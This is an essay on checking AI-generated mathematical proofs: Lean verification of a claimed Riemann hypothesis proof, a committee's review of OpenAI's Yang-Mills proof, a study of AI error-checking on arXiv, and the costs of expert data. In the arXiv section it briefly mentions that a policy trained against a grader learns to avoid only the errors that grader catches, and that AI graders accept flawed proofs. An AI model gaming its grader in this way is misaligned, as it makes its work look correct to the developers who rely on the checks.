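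Three weeks later, OpenAI announced three more discoveries and tried a different approach. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

### 250,000 pages that nobody published

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The AI-written draft ran to 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it inappropriate to dump them on other mathematicians, according to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026). He instead posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. At an hour a page, checking the draft would have taken 125 people a year. Cutts estimates that one person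 would need over 13 years just to read the code.

Checking it by machine took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what volunteers established:

1. The formal statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people tried it and got the same exported proof file.
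3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, as did several others in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

The mathematician Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

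Human referees have struggled with much shorter proofs. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recalls Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. The proof had some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were only 99% certain of it. Hales started a project to formalise the proof, which finished in 2014.

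Understanding the Riemann proof is taking longer than checking it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewrite that is about 76,000 lines long. Reading it at Cutts's speed would take 16 working days instead of 13 years, though each of its lines may contain more. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

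### Five experts and two weeks

One of OpenAI's three October announcements included a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version ran to 1,147 pages. OpenAI gave it to a committee chaired by David Gross, whose other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

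The committee started with the Lean version. Its paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

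On 3 November Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Six days later they announced that the Lean proof would go online (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*), so the check took about two weeks from OpenAI's announcement. The committee kept other material private until 25 November. Under criticism for holding it back, it then released everything it had and marked the rest as unassessed.

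As a rough upper limit, five people working full time for two weeks would spend 400 hours, or $40,000 at $100 an hour, which is cheap for a major result. The Riemann check was faster mainly because experts had agreed on the formal statement before anyone had a proof. A developer who wants to train a model on new research problems will often be in the committee's position, with no formal statement agreed in advance. It took leading specialists to notice the weakness in OpenAI's formal theorem. If a thousand statements each needed 400 hours, checking them would take 200 years of full-time work, although most statements are surely easier than this one.

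### Unpaid content moderators

DeMillo and Lipton call OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution". In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading it, criticising it, simplifying it and using it. Writing a proof now takes almost no effort, but reading one still takes a person's time. In their view, OpenAI is asking mathematicians to be its unpaid content moderators. They would rather OpenAI picked one interesting result and sent somebody to an American Mathematical Society meeting to defend it.

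They don't think Lean removes the need for this. Definitions can be wrong, as the history of Euler's formula shows. The formula relates the corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2

In Euler's formula, the sum is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside it. Mathematicians needed about a hundred years to work out which solids the formula covers, and a program could only have checked Euler's proof against whatever definition somebody gave it. Checkers can also be wrong. In the summer of 2026, Lean and an independent checker called Nanoda both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. DeMillo and Lipton argue that even a perfect check shows only whether a proof is verified and adds no understanding.

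The Yang–Mills committee's experience supports their point about definitions. Their point about software is weaker for the Riemann proof, because several checkers accepted it, including the two whose own reliability has been proved. They also predicted that formal provers would always fail on truly interesting theorems, but the Riemann proof refuted that the same month.

Learning only whether a proof is correct is less of a problem for training than for mathematics, because a reward for correctness needs only that one bit per attempt, provided the bit is nearly always right. A developer who also wants readable proofs still needs people, or something that imitates their judgment, to judge them.

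Fukui, a psychiatrist who describes himself as an outsider to mathematics, argues for trusting formal checks. Once people have settled on a statement, a program can decide whether a proof establishes it, so referees don't have to. Human judgement is still needed to choose the statement and, after the check, to understand why the theorem is true.

Fukui submitted a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for a mistake, because proofs of this claim almost always contain a hidden one and few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer advised him to formalise the argument in Lean instead. Fukui spent months doing so with AI coding agents and discovered that he had never proved a claim on which the whole argument depended.

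The reviewer was right and saved experts a lot of time. But a verdict like this would be useless as a training label because it was based on the problem's reputation, and a correct proof would probably have received the same verdict.

Other writers accept formal checking but worry about what it leaves undone. Benjamin Friedman's Proofs and Prompts essay, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, calls believing a Lean-checked result "basically an appeal to authority" and objects that people treated OpenAI's problems as solved on the day of the release. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that better automation makes the human decision about what a formal statement means more important. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) adds that agents can expand a formal library faster than anyone can read it.

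Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a public site where mathematicians can find gaps in AI-written proofs, repair them and get credit for the work. Trombetti has already posted some AI-written papers there without checking every detail, hoping that someone who cares about the problems will. This may well work for interesting theorems, but readers choose what to read, so the least appealing proofs could stay unchecked indefinitely.

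### Two major errors in 137 papers

Many mathematicians now ask an AI model to check their drafts. Tim Gehrunger, a researcher at ETH Zurich, describes a study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and his colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on the preprint server arXiv and search for counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and sorted by severity.

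| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |

The 1.46% is two papers out of 137, so the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 5%. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, especially as minor errors also roughly halved, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

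Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and corrected the errors it found. But over a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI, and he notes that errors in an AI-written argument may be harder for a model to detect. If so, some of the apparent improvement would come from GPT-6.1 Sol missing errors. The improvement would also be overstated if authors checked their drafts with similar models, because they would have removed only the errors that such models can detect, much as a policy trained against a grader learns to avoid only the errors that the grader catches.

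The search was also for false theorems rather than flawed proofs. If a paper misuses the extreme value theorem but reaches a true conclusion, no counterexample exists, and the paper counts as error-free. Since AI graders often accept flawed proofs, a low error rate in a study like this can't show that the arguments are sound.

### What laboratories pay for expert data

Many people repeat the claim that human data costs more than computing. Zhu and Kang compared the two for 2024 in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They divided the total estimated revenues of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox by the computing costs of training six models released that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By this measure, the labels were 3.1 times as expensive.

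The revenues include everything those companies sold, to any customer and for any model, while the computing costs cover only the final training runs of six models, without the earlier experiments or the price of building data centres. Both choices raise the ratio. But the revenues leave out what laboratories pay experts directly, which lowers it. The estimate is good evidence that laboratories spend a lot on human data, but it doesn't show that they spend more on it than on computing overall.

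Zhu and Kang also looked at the model MiniMax-M1, whose reinforcement learning used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing. They assumed each example cost $100, for a total of $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed price. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 per example, and old contest problems with known answers can cost less than that. Grading one proof at Hard2Verify's pace costs $250, and at that price the examples would cost $35 million.

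These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and there seems to be no comparable public estimate for 2026. Barber and Denain give a price range of $200 to $2,000 for a typical training task, but not the number of tasks laboratories buy. Figures for spending on labels would also leave out much of the checking described in this section, since dozens of volunteers rebuilt the Riemann proof. They probably won't include the workshops and conferences on understanding AI results that OpenAI has promised to fund, either.

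Bloomberg, which Zhu and Kang quote, put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at about $870 million. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 8.7 million hours of expert time, enough to check about 3.5 million proofs at Hard2Verify's pace. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions in a single training run.
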